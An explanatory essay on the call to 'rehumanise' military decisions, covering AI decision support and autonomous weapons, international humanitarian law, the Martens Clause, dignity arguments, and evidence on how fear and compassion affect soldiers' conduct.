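# Rehumanising military decisions: what the call means for autonomous weapons and human control

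## What the call to rehumanise military decisions responds to

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to strike them without a further human decision. Rehumanisation means restoring human judgement, feeling and responsibility to military decisions where technology has removed or weakened them.

The word "rehumanization" is rare. In February 2025, the lawyer Joanna Wilson used it in *AI, war and (in)humanity* to call for urgent change in military decision-making, arguing that emotions such as empathy and caution are part of good judgement in war. Wilson accepts AI as a tool in human hands. A longer article with nearly the same title, *AI, war & (in)humanity* (2025), adds a "humanity criterion", which would make humanity the test of whether and how armed forces may use AI.

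Many others make a similar demand in different words. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, want a treaty that keeps people in decisions to kill. Diplomats and lawyers more often ask for "meaningful human control", though they still dispute what the phrase means. All of them are reacting to a change in how militaries carry out attacks, which is easiest to see by following a single attack.

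### One attack, from objective to damage assessment

The call concerns two technologies. A decision support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Sari (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range and entered service in 1980. It needs no input from an operator at any stage, from searching for a threat to checking whether it has destroyed it.

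Military doctrine divides an attack into phases. Végh (2015) counts six in the "joint targeting cycle". Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, combine several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. In practice, military staffs move back and forth between phases or run several at once.

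In an invented case that follows real decision-making steps, a commander wants to stop rocket fire from a town. Stopping the fire is the objective, and so far software contributes little to setting objectives. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support at this level is probably still more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames that use AI may influence a commander's goals indirectly.

The staff then have to find something to strike. A decision support system can do much of the sifting. It can compare a man's movements and habits with those of suspected members of the rocket unit and, if they correlate, add him to a list of possible targets. It can also rank the list, so an analyst starts from an order of importance that no colleague worked out and may never look at the entries near the bottom. Suppose the top entry is a warehouse, supposedly full of rockets.

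Someone must then choose a weapon before the commander decides and assigns forces. Végh lists this as a separate step, called capability analysis and "weaponeering". Software is entering this step too. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. They also report a more hopeful use, in which AI improves estimates of civilian harm by mapping the critical infrastructure around a target.

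Execution comes next. For targets that turn up at short notice, which doctrine calls dynamic targeting, crews follow a more detailed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The allies do not fully agree on when a person confirms that the target is the one on the list. In a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), Italy maintains that only in dynamic targeting does this "positive identification" always fall within the execution phase. On that view, the crew on a pre-planned strike may be relying on an identification that someone else made while building the list. Decision support can also help during execution, for example by tracking a target's location. Israel has reportedly used a system that alerts operators when a listed person's phone reaches a given place.

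Autonomous weapons are used only at this step, but they change it more than any on-screen software does. Instead of a crewed aircraft, the commander might send a drone that circles over the town until it detects a rocket launcher. People make their decisions before launch, when they set a target profile (such as a shape or heat signature), an area and a time limit. The weapon then compares its sensor readings with the profile and strikes when they match. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the user who activates such a weapon does not know which object it will hit, or exactly where or when.

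Last, the staff assess the damage, and here again AI can help to prepare the report.

Decision support can therefore contribute to every phase of an attack without firing, while an autonomous weapon works in one phase and fires itself. If an autonomous weapon wrongly matches a civilian van to its target profile, it will hit the van unless something intervenes. If a decision support system wrongly lists the van as a target, harm follows only if a person believes the entry and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction between the two can be unclear. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which no operator does. Because the hardware is identical in both modes, a rule that named machines rather than ways of using them would miss cases.

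### The rules an attack must satisfy

Boulanin and colleagues set out the three main requirements that international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, places on people who make military decisions.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

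Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm looks disproportionate.

These duties fall on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever equipment they use. In the invented case, somebody has to be satisfied that the warehouse still holds rockets. Somebody also has to weigh the risk to the people living next door against an end to the rocket fire, with no common unit for comparing them. Statistical tools can inform that weighing, but Boulanin and colleagues hold that they cannot replace it, because the rule calls for a value judgement about a particular situation.

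That does not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), an early reply to the campaign for a ban, argues that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier has lawful uses, such as against a tank formation in remote desert or from a warship on the high seas, far from any shipping route. This rebuts the claim that the whole category is unlawful, but it does not justify using such a weapon over a town.

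### The principle of humanity and the Martens Clause

The specific rules rest on the principle of humanity, which holds that even in war people must limit suffering and respect human life and dignity. Lawyers usually pair it with the competing principle of military necessity. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 referred to the point at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". No treaty defines the principle, and some military manuals give it a narrow meaning, close to the ban on causing unnecessary suffering.

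Its most famous expression is the Martens Clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, proposed it as a compromise when the delegates could not agree on how to treat fighters who lacked prisoner-of-war status. In cases the treaties do not cover, the clause keeps civilians and fighters protected by established custom and by "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in an online casebook that a gap in the treaties never leaves people in a war wholly without protection. Later treaties repeat the clause, including the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977).

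Interpretations differ on what the Martens Clause adds to the rest of the law. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grouped them into three. Powerful states tend to prefer a narrow interpretation, in which the clause merely confirms that customary law still applies. Human rights organisations often prefer a broad one, which makes humanity and public conscience a source of law in their own right, so they could outlaw a weapon that no treaty mentions. On a moderate interpretation, the clause helps lawyers interpret existing treaties but cannot prohibit anything by itself. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law, apparently because of this disagreement. In Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series*, the legal researcher Paulina Rob recommends leaving it out of a new edition too, because nearly every interpretation makes it a rule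 about how to find or interpret other rules.

Human Rights Watch reads the clause broadly. In a 2018 report, summarised in *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), it found that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause. In its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), it told diplomats that the clause creates a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account. It added that people treat one another humanely because they feel compassion, which machines do not feel.

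Schmitt accepts that the clause is customary law but sees it as a failsafe for cases where treaty law is absent. He argues that so much treaty and customary law now governs weapons that a weapon that passed every other test would almost never be unlawful under the clause alone.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether there is a gap. Human Rights Watch thinks there is, and in its 2025 statement it asks states to fill it with a new treaty. This suggests that even supporters of the broad view would rather not depend on the clause alone. Public conscience is also hard to establish. Sparrow observes that most surveys find people deeply disturbed by autonomous weapons, but that answers change with the wording of the question and nobody has a reliable way to poll the world. Sparrow would look to open public deliberation instead, which takes time and has no obvious end.

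The moderate view is the safest basis for acting on the call to rehumanise. It supports a demanding interpretation of words such as "feasible" in the duty to take precautions, though not a ban. The dispute matters less for decision-support software, because the duty to verify targets already binds whoever uses it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) relies on this duty to argue that a force that deliberately cuts the time for verification cannot then plead lack of time.

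### Targets as data points, operators as rubber stamps

Dehumanising people means treating them as less than human. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes two forms. Animalistic dehumanisation likens people to animals, denying that they have reason and self-control. It works through contempt, disgust or hatred, as when wartime propaganda calls the enemy vermin. Mechanistic dehumanisation likens people to things, such as machines or data. It works through indifference and does not require hatred.

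Critics of military AI mostly have the mechanistic form in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, calls it "digital dehumanisation". It happens when someone turns people into data and then uses the data for decisions or actions that harm them, with automation replacing human involvement or responsibility. Connolly does not object to all digitised information about people. The paper sets out a scale of harms, from an unfair exam grade through a refused loan or a wrongly stopped welfare payment to a wrongful arrest, and puts autonomous weapons at the severe end.

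An autonomous weapon's sensors register a person as a set of measurements, perhaps weight, body heat and a pattern of movement. An algorithm compares these with a target profile, and if they fit, the weapon applies force. No one considers the person as a person at any point in this process. Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that treat people as data sets.

This complaint combines a worry about error with a worry about respect, and the two need separate answers. Connolly asks who draws up the profiles, from what data, and whether users can understand what they cover. Better engineering might resolve some of these concerns. But Connolly also holds that letting a machine make the decision undermines human dignity, which means that killing someone on a perfectly accurate match would still wrong them. Accuracy figures won't persuade people who accept this argument, though those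 who care only about the number of civilian deaths will find it hard to credit.

Decision support fits Connolly's definition less neatly. In the invented attack, the man on the list has become data, but that data still passes through an analyst and a commander before a bomb is dropped. Whether automation has replaced them depends on what they actually do. The second complaint is therefore that operators become rubber stamps, approving whatever the system proposes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can reduce the human to a "passive approver".

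The complaint holds only under some conditions. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) argues that AI changes the agency of military personnel, meaning their ability to make choices and act, rather than replacing them. Agency is spread between person and machine, and some arrangements leave the person more of it than others do. Militaries adopt these systems partly to give people more agency. Software that processes more intelligence than any team could should free analysts for harder thinking, but it could equally overwhelm them with proposals. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, rejects the question of whether AI makes fewer errors than humans do. People and software produce targeting results together, so measuring the software's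 performance alone gives little idea of who will be hit.

### What automation adds to an old problem

An obvious objection is that war dehumanised people long before computers. Lushenko notes that people have used dehumanisation throughout history to justify genocide, the seizure of native lands and racial segregation, none of which required an algorithm. Autonomous weapons do not remove contempt either, since the people who decide to send them can despise the enemy as much as any infantryman.

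Physical distance is not new either. Schmitt points out that pilots routinely attack aircraft they cannot see, and that nobody has seriously called their weapons unlawful for that reason. Putting people back into decisions also brings back their fear and misperceptions, which can lead to terrible mistakes even when they are close to the target. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close by two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, misidentified them by sight as Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

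The usual reply is that automation adds scale, speed and distance to what was there before. The evidence is firmest for scale. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits AI decision support with roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, or about one every minute and a half. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, an air power centre that works with the alliance, describes NATO's targeting organisation as designed and resourced for only a small number of targets a day, typically as single strikes. The comparison is loose, since a superpower's air campaign also depends on aircraft, munitions and political will, but no staff of ordinary size could develop 1,000 targets a day by hand.

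As the number of proposed attacks grows, reviewers have less time for each one unless the number of reviewers grows too. Human Rights Watch argues that AI-planned attacks can come so fast and in such numbers that meaningful precautions become difficult or impossible.

The reply about distance needs more care, because drones and missiles had already put thousands of kilometres between some attackers and their targets. Boulanin and colleagues describe distance in time, space and understanding, but Schmitt's comparison covers only space. A pilot who fires at an unseen aircraft has chosen that aircraft and fires at it immediately, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has chosen only a description of a target, which something will match later.

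It is much less certain that any of this makes people readier to kill. When Lushenko wrote in November 2025, nobody had empirically tested the claim that new weapons raise support for force by dehumanising their targets. In survey experiments on a related question, Lushenko and co-authors had found that changing the target's skin colour, location, sex or role did not raise support for American drone strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, where the description did not vary these details. Lushenko takes this as a sign that people's attitudes depend on how much they know about a target, or how human the target seems to them. That fits the complaint about data points fairly well, but the respondents were members of the public, and an analyst working through a target list may behave quite differently.

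## Settling what should be made human again

An armed force that wants to reverse the effects of automation has to decide what it has lost. If its analysts no longer feel anything about the people they propose to kill, more legal training won't restore that feeling. If they still feel a great deal but get only a few seconds for each target, they mostly need more time. Writers who call for rehumanising military decisions, including Wilson, tend to treat these losses as one.

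### The argument for a humanity criterion

Wilson gave the shortest version of the argument in an abstract for a June 2025 conference. Wilson defines military AI as a tool, "a technological means for strictly human ends". AI may help people decide and extend what they can do, but it should not replace them or take over their duties. Wilson warns that the way armed forces develop and use AI, along with people's attitudes towards it, could remove humanity from war and from the rules of war to an unprecedented degree. The proposed remedy is the humanity criterion, which is meant to give civilians and combatants the strongest protection possible.

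The definition is plainly wrong as a description of existing systems, because when a ship's gun finds and shoots its own targets, no person is making a judgement at that moment for it to assist. It makes better sense as a rule about how armed forces ought to use AI, but in that case it already contains much of what the criterion would add.

Both depend on a claim about emotion, which Wilson develops in the earlier blog post. Wilson holds that people need emotion to weigh a situation, restrain themselves and notice what a rule has missed, though many assume it gets in the way of moral reasoning. In this view, empathy and caution check violence, especially where distinction and proportionality are hard to apply. The post quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who wants combatants always to feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants. Wilson adds that arguably no algorithm could ever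 reproduce such inhibitions, however accurate it became. It follows that military decisions ought to stay difficult. Wilson made this case to newspaper readers that summer in The Herald's *Combat is morally messy* (2025).

Wilson concedes that emotions also lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty, and that some people welcome AI for this reason. Wilson replies that AI is arguably no more predictable than people, because users often cannot tell why a complex system produced a given output. This weakens the case for trusting machines, but it gives no reason to think that soldiers' compassion outweighs their rage, which is a factual question about combat.

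Wilson does not oppose all military AI, so software that sorts intelligence or estimates how many civilians live near a target can be consistent with Wilson's position, as long as a person makes the decisions. A weapon that selects people to kill seems to conflict with that position, though the post does not state this as a ban.

### What the criterion leaves open

Joanna Wilson's staff page at the University of the West of Scotland lists the longer article as a peer-reviewed publication in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, dated 20 February 2025, the same day as the blog post. Wilson's abstracts include the criterion and its purpose but no test for applying it. They leave open who would apply it, whether it covers the purchase of a system or each attack, and what would count as failing. A doctoral thesis on the same theme, also called *AI, war & (in)humanity*, may go further,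 but the University of Glasgow had embargoed it until 30 August 2026.

The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Deffenbaugh (2024), in *De-dehumanization*, notes that scholars distinguish humanity as humankind from humanity as a sentiment, the kindness that people owe each other. An indifferent officer who approves a terrible strike would meet a criterion that requires human presence, and an autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do might meet one that requires humane results. Wilson wants both human decision-makers and better protection and expects them to go together, but the abstracts offer no rule for cases where they don't.

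Deffenbaugh, a former policy adviser at the ICRC, also raises a problem of proof. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith defines dehumanisation as the belief that others are subhuman. Deffenbaugh finds this theory compelling but hard to use, because nobody can tell how someone who committed or tolerated a harmful act perceived the people harmed. Her own definition therefore covers acting as if someone were less than human, as well as seeing them that way. Rehumanising decisions raises the same difficulty, because an inspector cannot observe whether an officer felt compassion. But the inspector can find out whether the officer had time to think, knew who was in the building and was free to refuse. A practical version of the call will have to rely mostly on conditions like these.

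### Other things people have wanted to rehumanise

The word has an older use in reconciliation work, where rehumanising an enemy means helping people who have fought each other to see individuals again instead of a hated group. Deffenbaugh's similar term, "de-dehumanization", covers the ways law and humanitarian work oppose treating people as less than human. It applies well beyond the battlefield. Deffenbaugh points out, for example, that people who lose their identity papers in a war may be unable to work, marry or claim an inheritance, because officials no longer recognise them as full persons.

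The jurist Theodor Meron used "humanization" in a different sense, to mean the influence of human rights on the law of war. Under that influence, law that had largely been a set of bargains between states came to protect individuals for their own sake.

Wilson writes about the process of deciding on an attack. One of these projects can succeed without the others. An analyst may see the enemy as fully human but have no time to check a target, and an army could program a humane rule into a weapon that nobody supervises.

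### Feeling, judgement and responsibility

People who call for rehumanising military decisions may want to restore feeling and conscience, contextual judgement, personal responsibility, or the dignity of the person attacked. Most want more than one of these, but the measures for each differ.

Wilson is the clearest advocate of restoring feeling and conscience. That would mean putting someone capable of being troubled between a proposed target and the strike, and leaving that person free to hold back even when the attack is lawful. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who had earlier reported to the UN on unlawful killings, explains why that freedom matters. At present an attack must be legal, and a human being must also think it warranted in the particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement,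 so if its makers set it to use all the force the law allows, it will kill some people whom a soldier would have spared.

Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns calls the case extraordinary, so it is limited evidence about ordinary crews.

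*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that autonomous violence dehumanises the attackers as well as their targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. If so, adding a pause for moral reflection to each decision may achieve little when the same officer repeats it forty times a night.

Contextual judgement does not require any particular feeling. The scholar Pablo Kalmanovitz, whom Wilson quotes, argues that human judgement is indispensable because distinction and proportionality refer to what is reasonable. Heyns notes that a man with a gun may be a fighter, a police officer or a hunter, and that a fighter may be trying to surrender. He adds that a target's value changes during a war, and so does the amount of civilian harm the law permits. One way to keep this judgement human is to have a person with current information assess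 each attack while there is still time to stop it. Another is for commanders to confine autonomous weapons to places where such questions do not come up. Heyns points out that an operator who sends a weapon into an area without civilians has already applied distinction by choosing the area.

This reason for the call depends on the state of technology. Heyns imagines a blind comparison, modelled on the Turing test, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether people or machines chose the targets. If machines consistently matched or beat people, they would be capable of proper targeting, and anyone who cared only about good judgement would have no further objection. Writing in 2017, Heyns found it hard to see how anyone could translate notions such as "good faith" and "common sense" into computer programs. That doubt carries less weight now that models take instructions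 in ordinary language, although using words fluently still falls short of judging well on poor information in a war.

The most prominent recent text on personal responsibility is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, signed on 15 May 2026 and published on 25 May. An encyclical is among the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church, and Leo addressed this one to everybody. David Scheffer, a lawyer and former American ambassador for war crimes issues, summarises its position on war in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. Leo accepts self-defence "in the strictest sense" but wants the most rigorous ethical constraints on military AI, and believes autonomous weapons make it easier to resort to war. Scheffer considers these views solidly grounded in existing international law.

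Leo uses the word "disarm" for this task. At the presentation of the encyclical, he said that AI must be freed from logics that make it an instrument of domination and death. "Decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility," he added, as Maryann Cusimano Love quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). The encyclical spreads that responsibility widely. Leo writes that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. In a passage on social justice that Scheffer quotes, Leo traces injustice to structures and economic systems as well as to individual wrong choices. By that reasoning, blaming a wrongful strike only on the officer who gave final approval would be too simple.

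Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, is closer to the commander's own position. Filler argues that leaders must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience, and that even a justified decision to harm leaves what Filler, following the philosopher Michael Walzer, calls a "moral remainder", which someone has to carry. Wilson similarly argues that respect for humanity requires at least that someone accept responsibility for taking a life and be able to give the reasons.

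In practice, this requires a named person who will answer for the attack, a record of that person's reasons, and some way of holding accountable the people who built, bought and approved the system. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether automation leaves gaps in responsibility that no such arrangement can fill. Even if it doesn't, a name on a form proves little, because an officer who signs without understanding the case is answerable only on paper and may simply be a convenient person to blame.

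### The dignity of the person attacked

The arguments so far concern people on the attacking side. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and Heyns start instead with the person who may die. Both warn of the "dehumanisation" of lethal decisions and want a new international norm against leaving them to machines.

Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, argues that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement. In his view, people and states have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a person has determined, "in each and every case", that doing so is morally and legally legitimate. Heyns frames the point in terms of authority, arguing that human beings have no right to kill without applying their minds and so have no such right to pass on to a machine.

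Heyns separates two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?". Better engineering may resolve the first. The second applies even to enemy fighters whom the law allows soldiers to kill, because they keep their right to dignity after losing protection from attack. Someone who programs or launches an autonomous weapon makes the decision to kill in advance and in the abstract. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature rules that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider the individual. The person who meets the criteria is treated as an object to destroy and has nobody to appeal to.

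The analogy is weaker than it looks because, as Heyns acknowledges, the law of war already allows commanders to attack people by category, such as membership of enemy forces, without considering each one. An artillery crew shelling a trench, for example, has not thought about the individuals in it. Perhaps for this reason, Heyns asks for less than Asaro does. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force.

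Heyns acknowledges that if fully autonomous weapons came to aim better than people, a ban could lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented. He would still keep the ban, just as human rights law keeps the ban on torture even where torture might save someone.

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, finds the whole approach "unusual, almost bizarre". In *Army of None* (2018), he objects that no tradition in law, ethics or history has given combatants a right to a dignified death at their enemies' hands. Soldiers have burned, drowned and suffocated one another, and it is hard to see how a missile launched by an algorithm is a greater indignity.

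The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, by the retired American colonel Anthony Pfaff, quotes this objection and gives the best-known reply, from Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*. On this view, the case against autonomous weapons rests on the requirement that whoever kills must do so knowing that the target is a person, and must be open to reasons for not killing. It does not depend on death by robot being more horrible. Pfaff draws a comparison with a machine that sentences defendants in court, which could consider more data than any judge but could not ask whether it would have done the same in the defendant's place. Heyns's own reply is that people under attack seldom have a real chance of mercy, but until now they have always had some hope of it.

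The reply from respect answers Scharre's objection as stated, because it does not depend on how anyone dies. It is less clear whether this reply can justify a ban. Pfaff accepts the principle but uses it to argue against one. If a rule sometimes helps a person and never harms them, we can understand those who follow it as acting for that person's sake. An army may therefore show respect by adopting more precise machines. But the condition is strict, and lower overall casualties would not meet it if the machines increased the danger to some people, such as farmers who carry rifles.

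Other critics think the word "dignity" is too vague to support a ban. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's views, the Swiss diplomat and philosopher Ariadna Pop considers two meanings. If dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to choose for themselves, every weapon that kills violates it, not just autonomous ones. If it is a high rank that human beings hold over everything else, being killed by a virus would also violate it, which Pop finds counter-intuitive. But viruses normally spread without anyone sending them, whereas a person launches a weapon, and the wrong may lie in what that person has handed over to it. Pop's first point still holds against any version of the argument based only on what happens to the victim.

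Campaigners disagree about how far to rely on dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* would put it first in the case for a treaty. Sharkey (2018) argues that other weapons compromise dignity too, and that critics should draw on several objections. Sharkey's argument is stronger, not least because dignity provides little basis for objecting to decision support. As Pfaff notes, people who still make the decision to kill maintain respect for those it affects, even when they act on a machine's output.

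### A house at night

Another invented case shows the differences. At two in the morning, a commander receives a proposal. Software has linked a phone to a man who runs a rocket unit, and the phone is now in a two-storey house. The screen shows an estimate of three civilians inside. An aircraft overhead carries a bomb that would bring down the whole house, and the staff expect the man to leave at dawn.

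A force that wanted to restore feeling would start with the three civilians, because a number on a screen evokes little compassion. The staff would show the commander pictures of the house and share whatever they knew about the family. The commander would also need to be able to wait or refuse without harming their career. But if the man's rockets had killed two of the commander's own soldiers that afternoon, more feeling might lead the commander to approve the attack faster. The force could give the decision to an officer who never knew the soldiers, but that officer might be less cautious as well as less angry.

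For contextual judgement, the commander needs pictures less than answers to questions such as whether the man still has the phone or a cousin has borrowed it, and when the software counted the civilians. An estimate based on daytime movements will probably be too low at night, when everyone is at home in bed. If the man leaves at dawn, a strike on the open road might achieve the same thing with nobody else nearby. Someone on duty must be able to answer these questions, and someone must look at the house again just before the bomb falls, with the power to call off the strike. A commander could do all this conscientiously without feeling any emotion.

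Responsibility requires a written order with the commander's name and reasons, including the reason for not waiting. It also requires knowing who decided how strong the match between a phone and a man must be before the software proposes a strike. If the form requires only a signature, the commander can complete it in ten seconds, so it should also require something that only a person who had examined the case could supply, such as what would have changed the decision.

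Dignity gives the least expected result, because it can permit a bomb that may kill a family. The bomb is acceptable on this ground if the commander has really considered the people in the house and the expected harm is lawful. Heyns discusses a similar case, in which a senior commander is in a building among civilians, and compares flattening the building with sending in a weapon that finds and attacks only that person. Heyns thinks the second option could count as being under meaningful human control, because a human has picked the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. It would also spare the neighbours. Heyns might still give up the weapon if armies were likely to misuse it elsewhere, much as states banned anti-personnel landmines that have some lawful uses. Asaro, who objects to any weapon that can select a target and start an attack without direct human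 supervision, would presumably want an operator watching as it went in.

The answer changes if the instructions change slightly. Suppose the staff cannot supply a reliable image of the man's face, so they tell the weapon to attack any armed adult it finds on the upper floor. If the owner of the house hears a noise on the stairs and reaches for the rifle by the bed, the owner will fit a description the staff wrote for someone else.

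## Checking whether human feeling restrains violence

A soldier climbing those stairs in the weapon's place might see a frightened householder and hold fire, or might be frightened and shoot first. Wilson's case for keeping empathy and caution in military decisions depends on the first outcome outweighing the second. An armed force that puts more people back into its decisions risks lives on the same assumption.

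### What fear and anger do to soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposite view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that engineers can design armed robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment", so the robots will not panic or take revenge. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can wait until a suspect fires. Arkin thought the robots needed to behave better than soldiers do, but not perfectly.

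As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin pointed to a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. No earlier team had looked at ethical behaviour, according to the Army news item *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that about 10% of those surveyed admitted abusing non-combatants or damaging their property, and that fewer than half would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Misconduct rose with stress, and soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as the rest to have hit or kicked a non-combatant.

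These figures are self-reported, so the true rate could be higher. But the 10% includes both people who broke a door and people who beat a prisoner, and the survey covered rough treatment on the ground, which is quite different from a decision to bomb a house. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official takes a more positive view, calling anger a normal reaction in troops who have seen friends killed and crediting leadership and training for the fact that those with such thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted to at least one such act. Still, plenty of angry soldiers behave well, and their officers have some influence over which ones do.

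The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller made the fullest version of this objection in a 2023 article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps bad emotions under control. The article cites many experiments in support. In one, experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep and verbal abuse from superiors, and showed mental deficits larger than those caused by being drunk. In another, high anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. In a third, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either holding a gun or trying to surrender, and anxiety almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20%.

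Fatigue has a similar effect even when soldiers are not afraid. Soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Heller does not think better training would solve the problem. In a simulation of shipboard air defence, the task at which the crew of the USS Vincennes failed disastrously, trained officers gave too much weight to information that supported their conclusions, and the experienced officers were as biased as the novices.

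This evidence makes a strong case against leaving a split-second decision to somebody who expects to die, but a weaker one against relying on an officer who reviews a target from a headquarters. That officer may be exhausted or furious, but is not under direct threat. The experiments also measured stress, fatigue and anger but not compassion, so they don't show whether compassion restrains violence.

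### Whether compassion saves anyone

Heller considers compassion separately and doubts that it saves many civilians, mainly because most of them are killed by mistake. In one estimate Heller cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and in another it caused about half of those in Afghanistan. A kind pilot who mistakes a group of farmers for fighters will bomb them just as an indifferent pilot would. This seems right, so a limited budget for reducing accidental deaths should go to better information about targets before any attempt to make staff more compassionate.

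Heller also argues that soldiers who murder civilians almost certainly outnumber those who spare them out of compassion. At the time of writing, one monitoring project listed 20 places where armed groups or states were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. The comparison is hard to check, though, because massacres leave bodies but nobody records the people a soldier decided not to shoot. Many of these killings also follow orders, which a machine might carry out more reliably than a soldier would. Heller answers that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its operator wants. Some roboticists think this is possible, but a government planning a massacre seems to have little reason to buy such a weapon.

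Mercy to enemy soldiers may not even be a good thing. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer uses as an example of compassion. Some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten that he was exposed. They argued about whether to shoot him and eventually scared him away. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man could now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller points out that the spared man may have gone on to kill prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers did this often enough would lose the war.

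The sergeant had a point. But debating whether restraint is worth its drawbacks assumes that feeling did restrain those soldiers.

### Killing without passion

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but argue that some of the worst killing has been cold and orderly, and that taking the anger out of war does nothing to prevent it. One of their examples is a British method in the Second Boer War that didn't depend on anger. Forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded or captured, and cleared civilians off the land.

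Renic and Schwarz object to what they call "intensified systematization", in which classifying and calculating come to dominate the act of killing, and they think autonomous weapons always involve it. Once someone has put a person in a category, the differences that might have saved that person no longer count. Renic and Schwarz do not object to all systems in war, since the laws of war are themselves a system.

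Heller says that autonomous weapons make no decisions and only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. Developers train these systems as well as program them, so nobody has written down everything the weapon will respond to. The systems also improve by making errors, and in war those errors can kill people. Frequent updates make it hard to tell whether earlier tests still apply.

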